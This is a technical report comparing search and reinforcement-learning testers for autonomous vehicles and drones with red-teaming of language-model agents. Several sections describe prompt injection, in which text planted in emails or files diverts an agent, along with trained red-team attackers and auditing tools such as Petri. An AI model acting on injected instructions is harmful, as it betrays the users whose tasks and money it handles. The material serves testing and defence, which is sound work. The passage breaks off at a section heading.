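# From testing autonomous vehicles to red-teaming language-model agents: search, learning and the testing budget

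## Testing by search, red-teaming, and what offline and online mean

Search-based testing treats finding software failures as an optimisation problem. A program proposes tests, runs them, scores how close each one came to causing a failure, and uses the scores to propose better tests. Engineers commonly apply it to self-driving cars, both to single modules and to whole systems, according to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. Its targets now include language-model agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. In both fields, failures are rare, every attempt to find one takes time or money, and the tester usually cannot see inside the system.

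### Why random testing wastes runs

A run is one complete execution of the system under test on one test, and a testing budget is naturally counted in runs. Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator where a run took 3.6 minutes on average, so they could do about 167 runs in ten hours. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure per run. If random traffic makes the car fail once in a thousand runs (p = 0.001), the chance of seeing a failure in 167 runs is 15%. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, or 180 hours of simulation, which would produce three failures on average. As a rule of thumb, the tester needs 3/p runs for a 95% chance, which quickly becomes impractical as the system improves and p falls.

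And p can be very small. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines failure as a continuous safety measure dropping below a threshold, and treats the probability of failure in ordinary traffic as near zero. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) adds that driving environments have many dimensions, so the few dangerous combinations are scattered across an enormous space.

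Trying every combination in order is impractical. In *STELLAR*, a search-based tester for language-model applications, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) give a fairly modest example with eight features of a user's message, such as its topic or rate of misspelling, and five possible values for each. Testing all of the more than 390,000 combinations would take more than 20 days at five seconds a test.

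### Search as optimisation

To treat the search for failures as an optimisation problem, an engineer has to define four things. The *encoding* represents each test as a list of values that a program can change. The *fitness* is a number that measures how close a test came to causing a failure. The *oracle* is the rule or judge that decides whether a run counts as a failure, and the *budget* determines when the search stops. Fitness and oracle are easy to confuse. *Drivora* (2026), a software platform for testing driving systems, keeps them in separate components. Its oracle checks whether the car collided, while the search can use the minimum distance to other vehicles as feedback, which is the only useful signal before the first crash.

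The most common search method in this literature is the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate tests. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The algorithm creates new tests from the current population, runs them to measure their fitness, stores those that the oracle marks as failures, and selects the next population, repeating these steps until the budget runs out. New tests come from *crossover*, which recombines the values of two parents, and *mutation*, which changes a value at random.

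*OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues, 2023) includes a small scenario that illustrates one generation of a search. A car with automatic emergency braking drives down a straight road, and a hidden pedestrian starts to cross. Three numbers encode the test: the car's speed (1 to 22 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 metres per second), and the distance between them when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 60 metres). OpenSBT scores a run by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian and by the car's speed at that moment. Its oracle reports a failure when the distance reaches zero while the car is still moving.

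In the simulator, the pedestrian starts three metres to the side of the car's path, steps into it and freezes. Half a second later, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The table follows from these rules, which are invented for this example. Tests A to D are the random starting population, and E and F are their offspring.

| Test | Car speed (m/s) | Pedestrian speed (m/s) | Starting distance (m) | Closest approach (m) | Result |
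|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.8 | 25 | 1.9 | Car passes first |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 9.9 | Car stops |
| C | 12 | 1.5 | 58 | 19.0 | Car stops |
| D | 15 | 2.2 | 45 | 3.0 | Car stops |
| E | 18 | 2.2 | 25 | 0 | Collision |
| F | 15 | 0.8 | 52 | 0.2 | Car passes first |

None of the first four tests is a failure, so an oracle alone could not distinguish between them, but fitness can rank them. With the closest approach as the only score, selection picks A and D as parents, and crossover swaps their pedestrian speeds. One child, E, combines A's fast car and short distance with D's brisk pedestrian, who now reaches the car's path when the car is half a metre away, which results in a collision. The other child starts as D with A's slow pedestrian. Mutation then changes its distance from 45 to 52 metres, which gives F, a very near miss. The best four of the six tests, E, F, A and D, go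 forward. This generation took two new runs, and the search now has the collision in its archive and the near miss to work on.

A test with three parameters hardly needs a genetic algorithm, but AV-FUZZER's tests are larger. Each specifies a sequence of manoeuvres for every other vehicle on the road (change lane, follow the lane, speed up or slow down to a target speed). The fitness function compares the distance a vehicle can travel without hitting anything with the distance it needs to stop, and scores each run by its worst moment. Li and colleagues gave AV-FUZZER and a random tester ten hours each on two simulated roads. AV-FUZZER found five violations on the first road and eight on the second, while the random tester found none on the first and one on the second.

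Some of that margin comes from two additions, a local search around near misses and a restart from unexplored regions whenever progress stalls. The thirteen-to-one comparison also slightly overstates the method's advantage, because a search that works outwards from near misses will find variants of the same failure. Counting distinct types of failure is fairer, and AV-FUZZER still did much better, finding five types in 20 hours while the random tester found one in 200. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) still builds its two-stage search on AV-FUZZER's architecture.

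A genetic algorithm depends on near misses lying close to failures in the encoding, because the fitness of near misses can then guide each generation toward the failures. When a failure is surrounded by tests that look perfectly safe, fitness can't guide the search toward it, and the algorithm will do little better than random sampling.

### Reinforcement learning as the other engine

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by reward become more likely. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) describes a repeated cycle in which the learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward that indicates how much the action helped, and updates its *policy*, the mapping from observations to actions. When the learner is a tester, the environment contains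 the system under test, and the reward rises as that system comes closer to failing.

A genetic algorithm carries a set of tests from one run to the next, while a trained tester carries a policy, usually in the weights of a neural network, and can apply it to scenes that were not in its training. But training also takes runs. AV-FUZZER's comparison included a tester trained by reinforcement learning. In the same ten hours per road, it found three violations on one road and two on the other, more than random testing but fewer than the genetic search. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space, because the learner must encounter similar situations repeatedly to learn from them, which takes a very long time in a detailed simulator. The comparison covers only one learner on a short budget, and a longer budget might have changed the ranking.

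### Language-model agents and the wrong bill

The tasks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment for testing agents, are fairly typical of what agents do. An agent can manage email and calendars, message colleagues, make bank transfers or book travel, and some tasks need up to 18 tool calls in sequence. *AutoDojo* (2026) lists one of the banking tasks as a request to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". It classes the request as leaving a parameter open, because the user doesn't state the payee or the amount and the agent must get them from the file.

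Now suppose the folder also holds November's bill, which the user has already paid, and the agent pays it again. This is a failure even though nobody attacked the agent, and a red-teamer would want to know what causes it. Similar file names, a folder with many files or a vaguely worded request might cause it. Each of these can be a value in an encoding, like the pedestrian's speed. The oracle is simple too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo judges an attack with fixed check functions that inspect the environment after the agent has finished, for instance to see whether money has moved. A similar check would detect that the agent had paid the wrong bill.

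The analogy fits less well for fitness. A driving test can record that a car missed a pedestrian by 20 centimetres, but an agent either paid the wrong bill or did not, and the account balance doesn't show how close it came.

Much agent red-teaming concerns *prompt injection*, in which an outsider tries to divert the agent from the user's task by placing text in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the tester wanted. People can do this testing, but slowly. OpenAI says it built *GPT‑Red* (2026), a model trained to red-team other models, partly because human red-teaming is hard to scale up.

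### Three meanings of "offline" and "online"

Both words turn up constantly in this literature, and they mark at least three different distinctions.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) call a test offline when the tester gives a neural network a fixed set of recorded images and measures its errors. In an online test, the network drives a simulated car, and each steering command changes the next image. They tested three steering networks both ways in 90 scenarios, and the offline and online results disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of them. In all but two of the disagreements, the network passed offline and failed online.

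The reason is that small errors accumulate. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than a metre and a half from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which offline testing could replace online testing, but found no rule that predicted agreement between the two with more than 71% accuracy. The finding probably applies to agents too, since their small misreadings can also accumulate over a long chain of tool calls, but the study covers only steering.

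*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) calls genetic algorithms offline because they generate trajectories before the run, and reinforcement learning online because the learner can redirect the surrounding vehicles during the run. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms the same way for a drone-landing tester that pairs a genetic algorithm with a trained agent.

Red-teamers make this distinction under other names. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) calls an attack static if the tester writes every message before the session opens, and interactive if the tester writes each one after reading the replies so far. Even a ten-message attack is static if it is scripted in advance. In a middle form, the tester drafts a plan beforehand and revises it when a step fails.

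In machine learning, offline reinforcement learning uses only previously collected data, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In online reinforcement learning, the learner acts, observes what happens and learns from that. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends offline learning where exploration is expensive or dangerous, but warns of extrapolation error, because the learner cannot try actions that its data doesn't cover. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that "batch" reinforcement learning sometimes means offline learning and sometimes a process that keeps gathering data between batches.

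The same method can be online in one sense and offline in another. AV-FUZZER tests a complete driving system in a closed loop, so it is online for Ul Haq and colleagues, but it fixes each scenario in advance, so it is offline for Liang and Zheng. A red-teaming model that learns from fresh attempts but writes all its text before each session is online in the machine-learning sense and offline in the MARL-OT sense. In this report, *offline search* means search in which each test is fully decided before its run starts, and *in-run steering* means choosing the tester's next action during the run, in response to what the system does.

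### A two-by-two table of testers

Whether a tester steers is separate from whether it has been trained. "Trained" here means that reinforcement learning has updated the tester's weights using the results of many runs. An ordinary language model instructed to probe another model counts as untrained, despite its general training.

| | Untrained tester | Trained tester |
|---|---|---|
| **Test fixed before the run** | Vehicle: AV-FUZZER. Agent: STELLAR | Vehicle: RIGAA. Agent: TriPlay-RL |
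| **Test steered during the run** | Vehicle: no pure example; the nearest is the rule-based part of MARL-OT. Agent: Petri | Vehicle: MARL-OT. Agent: possibly GPT-Red |

Like AV-FUZZER, STELLAR searches with a genetic algorithm. It evolves combinations of features and has a language model turn each combination into a user's request, such as one for an Italian restaurant rated at least four. It then submits the request to the system being tested. STELLAR tests question-answering assistants, which do less than a full agent, but the search loop is the same.

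*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes RIGAA as building a pre-trained reinforcement-learning agent into the evolutionary search that generates the tests. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a red-team model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and an evaluator's scores drive the training. The target is again a language model without tools.

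Petri is the clearest example of steering without training. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool, an auditor model reads a short brief, invents a user and a setting, and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with the target. The auditor adapts to the target's replies, and when one approach fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic, which originally developed Petri, has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rollback makes runs harder to count, because one audit can contain several attempts from the same point in the conversation.

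The vehicle side has no equally clean example. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand note that a genetic search cannot steer a simulation while it runs, because it gets its fitness score only after the simulation has finished. MARL-OT comes closest, with hand-written rules that take over a nearby vehicle when it reaches a certain position relative to the car under test. But a trained policy controls that vehicle the rest of the time, so the method as a whole belongs in the trained column.

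GPT-Red is the least certain entry. OpenAI says that GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and iterates, which could describe turns within one run or a series of separate runs. Its trial on an office vending machine run by an AI agent looks more like learning between runs, because GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy before deploying one against the real agent.

The doubt matters because training is now so common. *AutoPI* (2026) names GPT-Red among five recent prompt-injection attackers that use reinforcement learning, and counts many of the strongest attackers in that group. When the injected text sits in an email or a file, the tester has typically finished writing it before the agent starts work. Such a tester learns across runs but does not steer within one, so it belongs in the same row of the table as a genetic algorithm. Both write fixed tests, so it makes sense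 to compare them on equal budgets. The trained agent in GARL, however, moves obstacles while the drone descends. Its results reflect steering and training together, so they cannot show what training alone would add for a red-teamer that submits fixed text.

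## How genetic search and a trained agent were combined to test drone landing

GARL tests software that lands a delivery drone on a printed marker. The drone flies to a GPS coordinate near the marker, looks for the marker with its camera on the way, stops when it has confirmed a sighting, and descends. Fog can hide the marker, and a dog can walk under the drone. Liang and colleagues, at Macquarie University and the drone company Skyy Network, used a genetic algorithm to choose everything that stays fixed during a run, such as fog, and a trained agent to move people, dogs and birds while the drone is landing. They published the method at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025, eighteen months after a first version under another name.

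### What the genetic algorithm controls

GARL encodes each test as a *chromosome*, the usual term in genetic algorithms, with three parts. Nine numbers describe the weather and light: dust, fog, rain, snow, falling leaves, leaves on the ground, snow on the ground, wetness and the position of the sun. Two more give the marker's position, which can put it in shadow or glare. The last part gives each moving object's type, starting point and speed. With a person, a dog and a bird, the chromosome has 20 numbers. Liang and colleagues keep the weather settings between 0 and 0.15, where 1 is the simulator's maximum, so that the search can't cause failures simply by covering the marker in snow.

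Each run gets three scores. One is the distance between the marker and the place where the drone came down. Another is the time the landing took, because hovering drains the battery quickly (one commercial model can hover for only two minutes). The third is diversity, the test's average distance from the other tests in its generation:

Dᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the chromosome of test i, k is the number of tests in the generation, and d is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers.

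None of the three scores measures how close an obstacle came to the drone. If a dog passes 20 centimetres from the landing gear, the run scores no higher than an uneventful one, unless the dog also delays the drone or pushes it off target. So the fitness function lacks the near-miss signal that a genetic search depends on to find collisions.

GARL ranks tests on three scores using NSGA-II, a standard algorithm. One test *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose that in test A the drone lands 1.4 metres off target after 40 seconds, in test B 0.3 metres off after 110 seconds, and in test C 0.2 metres off after 38 seconds, and that all three are equally unusual. Larger misses and longer landing times score better, so A and B both dominate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so they rank together above C. With this ranking, nobody has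 to decide how many seconds are worth a metre. *RLaGA* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the method, added distance to time, so time can outweigh distance unless someone rescales them.

After each generation, GARL pools the parents with their offspring, ranks the pool and keeps the best as the next parents. It then swaps everything beyond a random cut point between the chromosomes of neighbouring parents. Each value in the resulting children has some chance of mutating.

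When GARL mutates a value, it draws several random candidates and keeps the one with the largest total distance from the values already in the generation. Suppose four tests have fog settings of 0.01, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.13, and the candidates are 0.07, 0.10 and 0.14. The total distances are 0.22, 0.22 and 0.28, so GARL chooses 0.14, although the generation already has two values close to it and none near 0.07.

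The same thing happens with any numbers, because a sum of distances to fixed points is a convex function and is always largest at the lowest or highest candidate. The mutation therefore pushes settings toward the ends of their ranges and does little to fill gaps in the middle. A rule that maximised the distance to the *nearest* existing value would have chosen 0.07.

### What the trained agent controls

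A deep Q-network (DQN) controls the moving objects. This neural network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. Every half second, it receives the x and y offsets from the marker of both the object and the drone, then moves the object up, down, left or right, or keeps it still. Its inputs do not include altitude, so they show whether the drone is over the marker but not how far it still has to descend.

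In training, the agent earns reward for hiding the marker from the drone's camera and for hitting the drone. The reward for hiding is the marker's true area in the camera image divided by the area that the system still detects. Hiding half of the marker earns 2 at each step, and hiding three quarters earns 4. The agent earns nothing if the marker is fully visible or fully covered. A collision earns 1 and ends the episode (a single training run). The agent can therefore earn more by staying over the marker than by hitting the drone. In practice, hiding the marker probably also makes a collision more likely, because an object over the marker is in the drone's way.

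Reinforcement learning in the full simulator would have been slow, so Liang and colleagues trained the agent in a surrogate, a faster stand-in for the full test environment. The surrogate uses the same simulation engine but contains only a marker in a fixed place, one moving object, and a drone that knows where the marker is and flies straight to it. It also leaves out the animation of moving objects. Training took about 12 hours. It did not include the path planner that the agent would later help to test, but relative positions mean the same thing on any map, so what the agent had learned could carry over. In the full simulator, copies of the trained agent control several objects at once.

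### How the two halves interact

GARL uses the agent from the first random generation, rather than waiting for the genetic algorithm to find dangerous scenes. It loads a scene, and the agent moves the objects until the drone lands or crashes. GARL then scores the scene, so the genetic algorithm ranks each scene together with what the agent did in it. For example, a marker beside a bench might be harmless when a dog wanders at random but dangerous when the dog heads for the marker. GARL will tend to keep that scene, while a genetic search without the agent might well discard it.

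The agent's weights no longer change during testing, so it doesn't learn from the failures that the search finds. Its behaviour still affects the scores, which the search uses to produce the next scenes. RLaGA linked the agent and the search slightly more closely, because its fitness function included a term based on the agent's accumulated reward. The final version drops that term and adds diversity as an objective.

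A similar division would be possible for a language-model agent. The genetic algorithm could choose the files in a folder and the wording of the task, and a trained tester could play a colleague who sends messages while the agent works.

### The experiment

Liang and colleagues used GARL to test three successive landing systems. The oldest detects the marker with conventional image processing, and the second uses a neural network. The third, MM-MLS, adds a path planner, Ego-planner, to avoid obstacles. A run counts as a violation if the drone hits something or lands more than 1.5 metres from the marker's centre. On Court, a map with concrete basketball courts, the violation rate fell from 71.50% for the oldest system to 30.96% for the second and 20.60% for the third. On Lawn, a grassy map, it fell from 42.75% to 38.25% and then 17.11%.

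They then compared GARL with five other testers on MM-MLS, the system that their industry partner had deployed:

- Random testing chooses the whole scene at random, including where each object starts and where it goes.
- Genetic search alone has GARL's objectives and also chooses each object's destination, but nothing steers the object during the run.
- The trained agent with random scenes is GARL without the genetic algorithm.
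- An "online" learner changes the weather and moves objects during the run.
- An "offline" learner makes small edits to the scene between runs.

Liang and colleagues gave each tester 400 runs on each map, repeated every experiment three times and averaged the results. A tester's *parameter distance* is the average distance between the chromosomes of the tests it generated.

| Tester | Violations, Court | Violations, Lawn | Runs to tenth violation, Court | Runs to tenth violation, Lawn | Parameter distance |
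|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARL | 20.60% | 17.11% | 42 | 76 | 0.19 |
| Genetic search alone | 14.25% | 9.23% | 73 | 113 | 0.16 |
| Trained agent, random scenes | 14.19% | 13.53% | 67 | 108 | 0.13 |
| Online learner | 12.75% | 5.94% | 104 | 141 | 0.13 |
| Random testing | 9.37% | 8.52% | 205 | 112 | 0.13 |
| Offline learner | 2.25% | 2.13% | Not reached | Not reached | 0.12 |

GARL came first on both maps, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. In the abstract, Liang and colleagues report an advantage of "up to 18.35%" in violation rate and 58% in diversity. Both figures compare GARL with the offline learner. The first is the difference in percentage points between their violation rates on Court (20.60 − 2.25), and the second is based on their parameter distances (0.19 against 0.12). The offline learner found about a quarter as many violations as random testing did, so beating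 it is very weak evidence for GARL. In the conclusion, Liang and colleagues also drop the "up to" and write that GARL detects 18.35% more violations than existing methods.

It is fairer to compare GARL with its strongest competitor. On Court that is genetic search alone, and GARL's violation rate is 6.35 percentage points higher, which means about 25 more violations in 400 runs, or 45% more. On Lawn it is the trained agent with random scenes, and GARL's rate is 3.58 points higher, which means about 14 more violations in 400 runs, or 26% more. GARL also leads genetic search alone by 19% in parameter distance. These are still useful gains. Each violation rate is based on 1,200 runs, so chance alone would typically shift it by about one percentage point. The lead on Court is clearly larger than that, but the lead on Lawn is less certain.

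The counts of runs to the tenth violation are less trustworthy. Random testing doesn't learn, so its violations should arrive at a steady pace. On Court, a rate of 9.37% should put the tenth violation at about run 107, but the table reports run 205. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap in an average of three repeats.

### What each half contributes

Four of the six testers cover every combination of random or evolved scenes with or without the trained agent, so they can be compared to separate the effect of evolving the scenes from that of adding the agent. The baseline is random testing, which uses neither evolved scenes nor the agent.

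| Added to random testing | Gain on Court (points) | Gain on Lawn (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 4.88 | 0.71 |
| Trained agent | 4.82 | 5.01 |
| Both (GARL) | 11.23 | 8.59 |

On Court, genetic search and the trained agent contribute about equally. On Lawn, when each is used alone, nearly all the gain comes from the trained agent, and the gain from genetic search is small enough to be noise. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the drone fails on each map. Court has white lines, red areas and tree roots that the drone can mistake for a marker, so much depends on the light and the marker's position, which the genetic algorithm controls. Lawn is uniformly green, which makes the marker easy to detect, and most violations there are collisions. Genetic search struggles to find these, and the lack of a near-miss score is a likely reason.

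Genetic search and the trained agent together gain more than the sum of their separate gains, by 1.5 points on Court and 2.9 on Lawn. This extra gain could mean that evolved scenes give the agent better opportunities. The results are also compatible with two separate benefits that add up, because the uncertainty in the extra gain is about two points even if we treat all the runs as independent.

The tester called "genetic search alone" also lacks the special mutation, and it has to search for one extra value for each object, its destination. Some of GARL's lead over it, 6.35 points on Court and 7.88 on Lawn, may therefore come from the mutation. A cleaner comparison isolates the genetic algorithm by keeping the trained agent and replacing only the source of scenes. In that comparison, genetic search adds 6.41 points on Court and 3.58 on Lawn.

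The RLaGA experiments included the missing comparison, a genetic search with the special mutation but no trained agent. Each method used 300 tests, in 15 generations of 20.

| Tester in the first version | Violations, Ground | Violations, Lawn |
|---|---|---|
| RLaGA (search and agent) | 50.60% | 35.26% |
| Same search without the agent | 16.07% | 39.58% |
| Genetic search with ordinary mutation | 28.41% | 15.39% |
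| Random testing | 41.36% | 30.24% |

On Ground, a city-like map with concrete landing areas, removing the agent lowered the result by 34.5 points. On Lawn, the search did 4.3 points better without the agent, but a gap that small could be chance in 300 runs. Random testing beat the ordinary genetic search on both maps and beat the special one by 25 points on Ground. A search that scores only distance and time can evidently concentrate on the wrong scenes and do worse than random testing.

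Liang and colleagues call the result on Lawn marginal and point out that only the full combination found every type of violation on both maps, within 64 runs on Ground and 70 on Lawn. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the agent, since a tester wants to find different kinds of failure as well as many failures. But the test that isolated the agent's effect on the violation *rate* had opposite results on the two maps, and the 2025 experiments did not include that test.

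### The cost of training

The main table compares testers on equal numbers of runs, which leaves out the time spent training the agent. A session of 400 runs took about 12 hours with the trained agent and 11 hours without it. Training took another 12 hours, enough for more than 400 further runs of genetic search. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the agent needs training only once for all the maps, so the training time per test session falls each time a tester reuses the agent. They didn't try shorter or longer training, so their results cannot show how much of a testing budget should go to training.

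They also credit the genetic algorithm with making the training itself cheaper. The agent converged, meaning that its performance levelled off, after 800 episodes. A learner that had to control the whole scene needed 4,200. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that a learner with the full scene fails to converge even in the surrogate, so the second number is uncertain.)

The saving is probably real, but it came from giving the agent less to control, not from genetic search. No genetic algorithm runs during the surrogate training, where the marker stays in one place and the agent controls a single object. Any other method of choosing the weather and the marker's position would have reduced the agent's work equally, including a random generator, which is what the tester that pairs random scenes with the trained agent uses. The figures support the more general advice that the learner should control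 only the parts of the test that have to change during the run.

### Failures that only the agent exposed

Liang and colleagues sorted the violations by hand into five types and tried to recreate most of them with a real drone.

| Violation | Example in the simulator | Check with a real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Landing in the wrong place | The drone takes a reflection on the ground for the marker | Reproduced: the system detected a person in a black hoodie as the marker |
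| Not detecting the marker | Fog, with an object covering part of the marker | Reproduced: a branch partly covered the marker |
| Hitting a static object | The drone strikes branches around the marker | Not attempted, for safety |
| Hitting a moving object | A dog walks up to the marker and the drone keeps descending | Partly reproduced: a ball crossed the depth camera's view without changing the depth data |
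| Planner crash | An object moves under the drone, and the planner stops with an error | Reproduced: a chair pushed quickly under the drone caused the same error |

Only GARL and the trained agent with random scenes found the last two failure types. This is the study's best evidence for steering objects during the run, and the violation rates don't capture it. Both failures depend on timing, because an object has to reach the space under the drone during the last part of the descent. An object with a preset path gets there only if its start, speed and destination all happen to fit the drone's flight, which varies with the weather and the marker's position. An agent that reads the drone's position twice a second can correct the object's course during the run. The online learner could also move objects during the run but found neither type, so steering seems to require a competently trained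 agent to be useful.

The outdoor checks were careful but limited. The team worked at half scale on a lakeside lawn, with a marker 75 centimetres wide and the drone 5 metres up. To check for collisions, they had the drone hover while its software planned a landing, then inspected the planned path without letting the drone follow it. They recreated the causes they had diagnosed rather than replaying whole simulated scenes. The checks confirm that the real software has these weaknesses, but they don't measure how often the weaknesses would matter in service.

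Later work on the same family of landing systems supports the diagnosis that the planner was at fault. In *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a version with the same detector and planner as MM-MLS in a fixed set of simulated scenarios on ten maps. It landed successfully in 42% of the scenarios and collided in 49%. After the team replaced the planner and the way the drone maps obstacles, successful landings rose to 84% and collisions fell to 3%. They flew only this successor outdoors because the older versions behaved too riskily near trees and water.

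A system's violation rate under GARL is a poor measure of its reliability. MM-MLS failed in about a fifth of the runs when GARL was used to search for failures, while a system with the same detector and planner failed in 58% of scenarios chosen without such a search. The maps were different, and some had large buildings that the planner couldn't get around.

The successor's success rate then dropped from 84% to 72% when Schroder and colleagues ran its software on the drone's small onboard computer, which sometimes produced a new path too late. Outdoors, the most serious new problem was GPS drift. GARL could not have found it because its simulator supplies exact GPS data that cannot be changed. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) therefore follow simulation with hardware-in-the-loop testing, which includes the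 drone's own computer.

### The same design in traffic

GARL's advantage did not carry over when its inventors adapted it to cars. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used it as one of several baselines for testing the Apollo driving software on four simulated maps, each with 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Each method had 400 runs per map, and the team repeated the experiment four times. Averaged across the maps, the violation rate was 18.9% for GARL and 19.1% for genetic search alone. Each method had the higher rate on two maps, and the difference on any map was at most 1.4 percentage points. GARL's agent had also trained for 1,000 episodes on each map, whereas the drone version trained once for all its maps.

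One likely reason is that genetic search had more control over how objects moved in this experiment. In the drone study it could set only an object's start, speed and destination, but in the driving study it scripted ten actions for each road user, using the same manoeuvres as the agent. Part of the agent's lead in the drone tests may therefore have come from more varied movement, which a script can also provide, rather than from its ability to react. The agent's reward was also cruder in the driving study, since it measured only how close a road user was to the car. And GARL was a baseline for the team's newer method, so they had little reason to tune it.

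The newer method replaces the genetic algorithm with a generator that spreads scenes widely over the map, then shifts them toward situations that a learned model predicts are dangerous. Liang and colleagues also ran this generator with the same kind of trained agent that GARL uses. The violation rate rose by 2.9 to 3.8 percentage points on all four maps, to an average of 22.3%.

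## Other combinations of search and learning in driving tests

In GARL, the trained agent takes part in every scene the genetic algorithm proposes. Other teams have combined search and learning in other ways, usually to save simulator time. Some train an agent first and give its output to the search, some do the learning during the testing session, and one uses learning only to choose which simulator runs each test.

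### Learning first, to give the search a better start

A genetic algorithm normally starts from random tests, so it can spend much of a short budget on harmless ones. RIGAA replaces part of the first population with tests from a trained agent. *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) used it to design roads that make a car leave its lane. The agent builds a road one segment at a time, choosing each segment's direction, length and angle. During training, a few equations that approximate a car's motion replace the simulator, and the agent earns more reward the further this simple car strays from the road. Training took 2.5 million steps, which would take more than a year to score in a full simulator, even at 20 seconds each.

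What the agent learned from the equations carried over to the BeamNG simulator. On the agent's roads, an average of 66% of the car's area was outside the lane at the worst moment, compared with 35% on random roads. The agent's roads were somewhat less varied.

Humeniuk and colleagues let the agent supply 40% of the first population. They also tried 20%, 60%, 80% and 100%, running the search 30 times for each share, and found almost no difference. The average score of the final roads stayed between 8.84 and 9.12, with no trend. In a second task, designing mazes for a walking robot, the average score rose about 4%, from 205.7 to 213.7. Searches that started entirely from random tests scored 8.38 on roads and 182.0 on mazes, so most of the benefit came from the first 20%.

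But these scores came from the surrogate, and the agent had trained to maximise the same measure. The surrogate was also fast enough to allow 65,000 evaluations per search on roads, which gives a search plenty of time to recover from a poor start. A two-hour search in the simulator allows a few hundred runs at most, so the share could matter more there, but the team did not vary it there.

RIGAA found an average of 25.7 failures per two-hour search in BeamNG, over at least ten repeats. AmbieGen, which runs the same genetic algorithm from a random start, found 20.6, and Frenetic, another road generator, found 14.0. RIGAA and AmbieGen differ only in their first population, so the learned start led to about 25% more failures being found. The two hours do not include training, although many searches can use the same trained agent.

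### Learning a manoeuvre, then searching for places to use it

RIGAA's agent designs the road and never acts during a run. In *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), the agent drives a second car on a simulated two-lane highway and tries to make the car under test crash. To discourage the agent from just ramming it, *Dynasto* counts a collision as valid only if the agent kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. The agent earns 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one.

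After 3,000 runs, training stops and a genetic algorithm runs another 1,000 tests. For each test, it selects a failure recorded during training and replays the agent's actions with different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, so the agent's car no longer reacts to anything. In-run steering finds a dangerous manoeuvre, and offline search then looks for other situations in which that manoeuvre causes a crash.

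The budget of 4,000 runs includes the training runs, which also count as tests because the agent trains in the same simulator against the same car. Valid collisions during training go into the total. Humeniuk and colleagues repeated each experiment at least ten times and found 60% to 70% more valid failures with Dynasto than with the same kind of agent trained for all 4,000 runs. The other baselines did worse: random actions, a genetic search over fixed sequences of actions, and an earlier learner rewarded for any collision. The genetic search beat that earlier learner, so a badly chosen reward can cancel the advantage of steering.

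This comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many failures the search finds in the last 1,000 runs. Let F be the number of failures that the agent finds in 4,000 training runs. If the first 3,000 runs go the same way in both methods, the search must find at least 0.6F more failures in the last 1,000 runs than the agent would have found in them. The agent averages only 0.25F per 1,000 runs. An earlier switch to search might therefore have found even more failures, but it would also have left the search with fewer recorded failures to replay. The team never varied the split between training and search.

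Some of the gain could come from the wider choice of starting conditions. The agent trained with both cars travelling straight ahead at 25 metres per second, while the search could also vary headings and use speeds from 20 to 29. To check this, the team replaced the genetic algorithm with random choices from the same ranges. For one of the two driving controllers, random choice was not significantly better than the agent alone, and the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random choice.

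Humeniuk and colleagues also tried evolving the starting conditions while the agent was still learning. The sequential version, which finishes training first, found 11.4% more failures for one controller and about 78% more for the other. They attribute this to the stability of optimising one thing at a time. That makes sense, because if the agent keeps changing, a scene's high score in one generation may mean little in the next. However, the experiment was small, with two vehicles in a two-dimensional simulator.

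### Steering several vehicles

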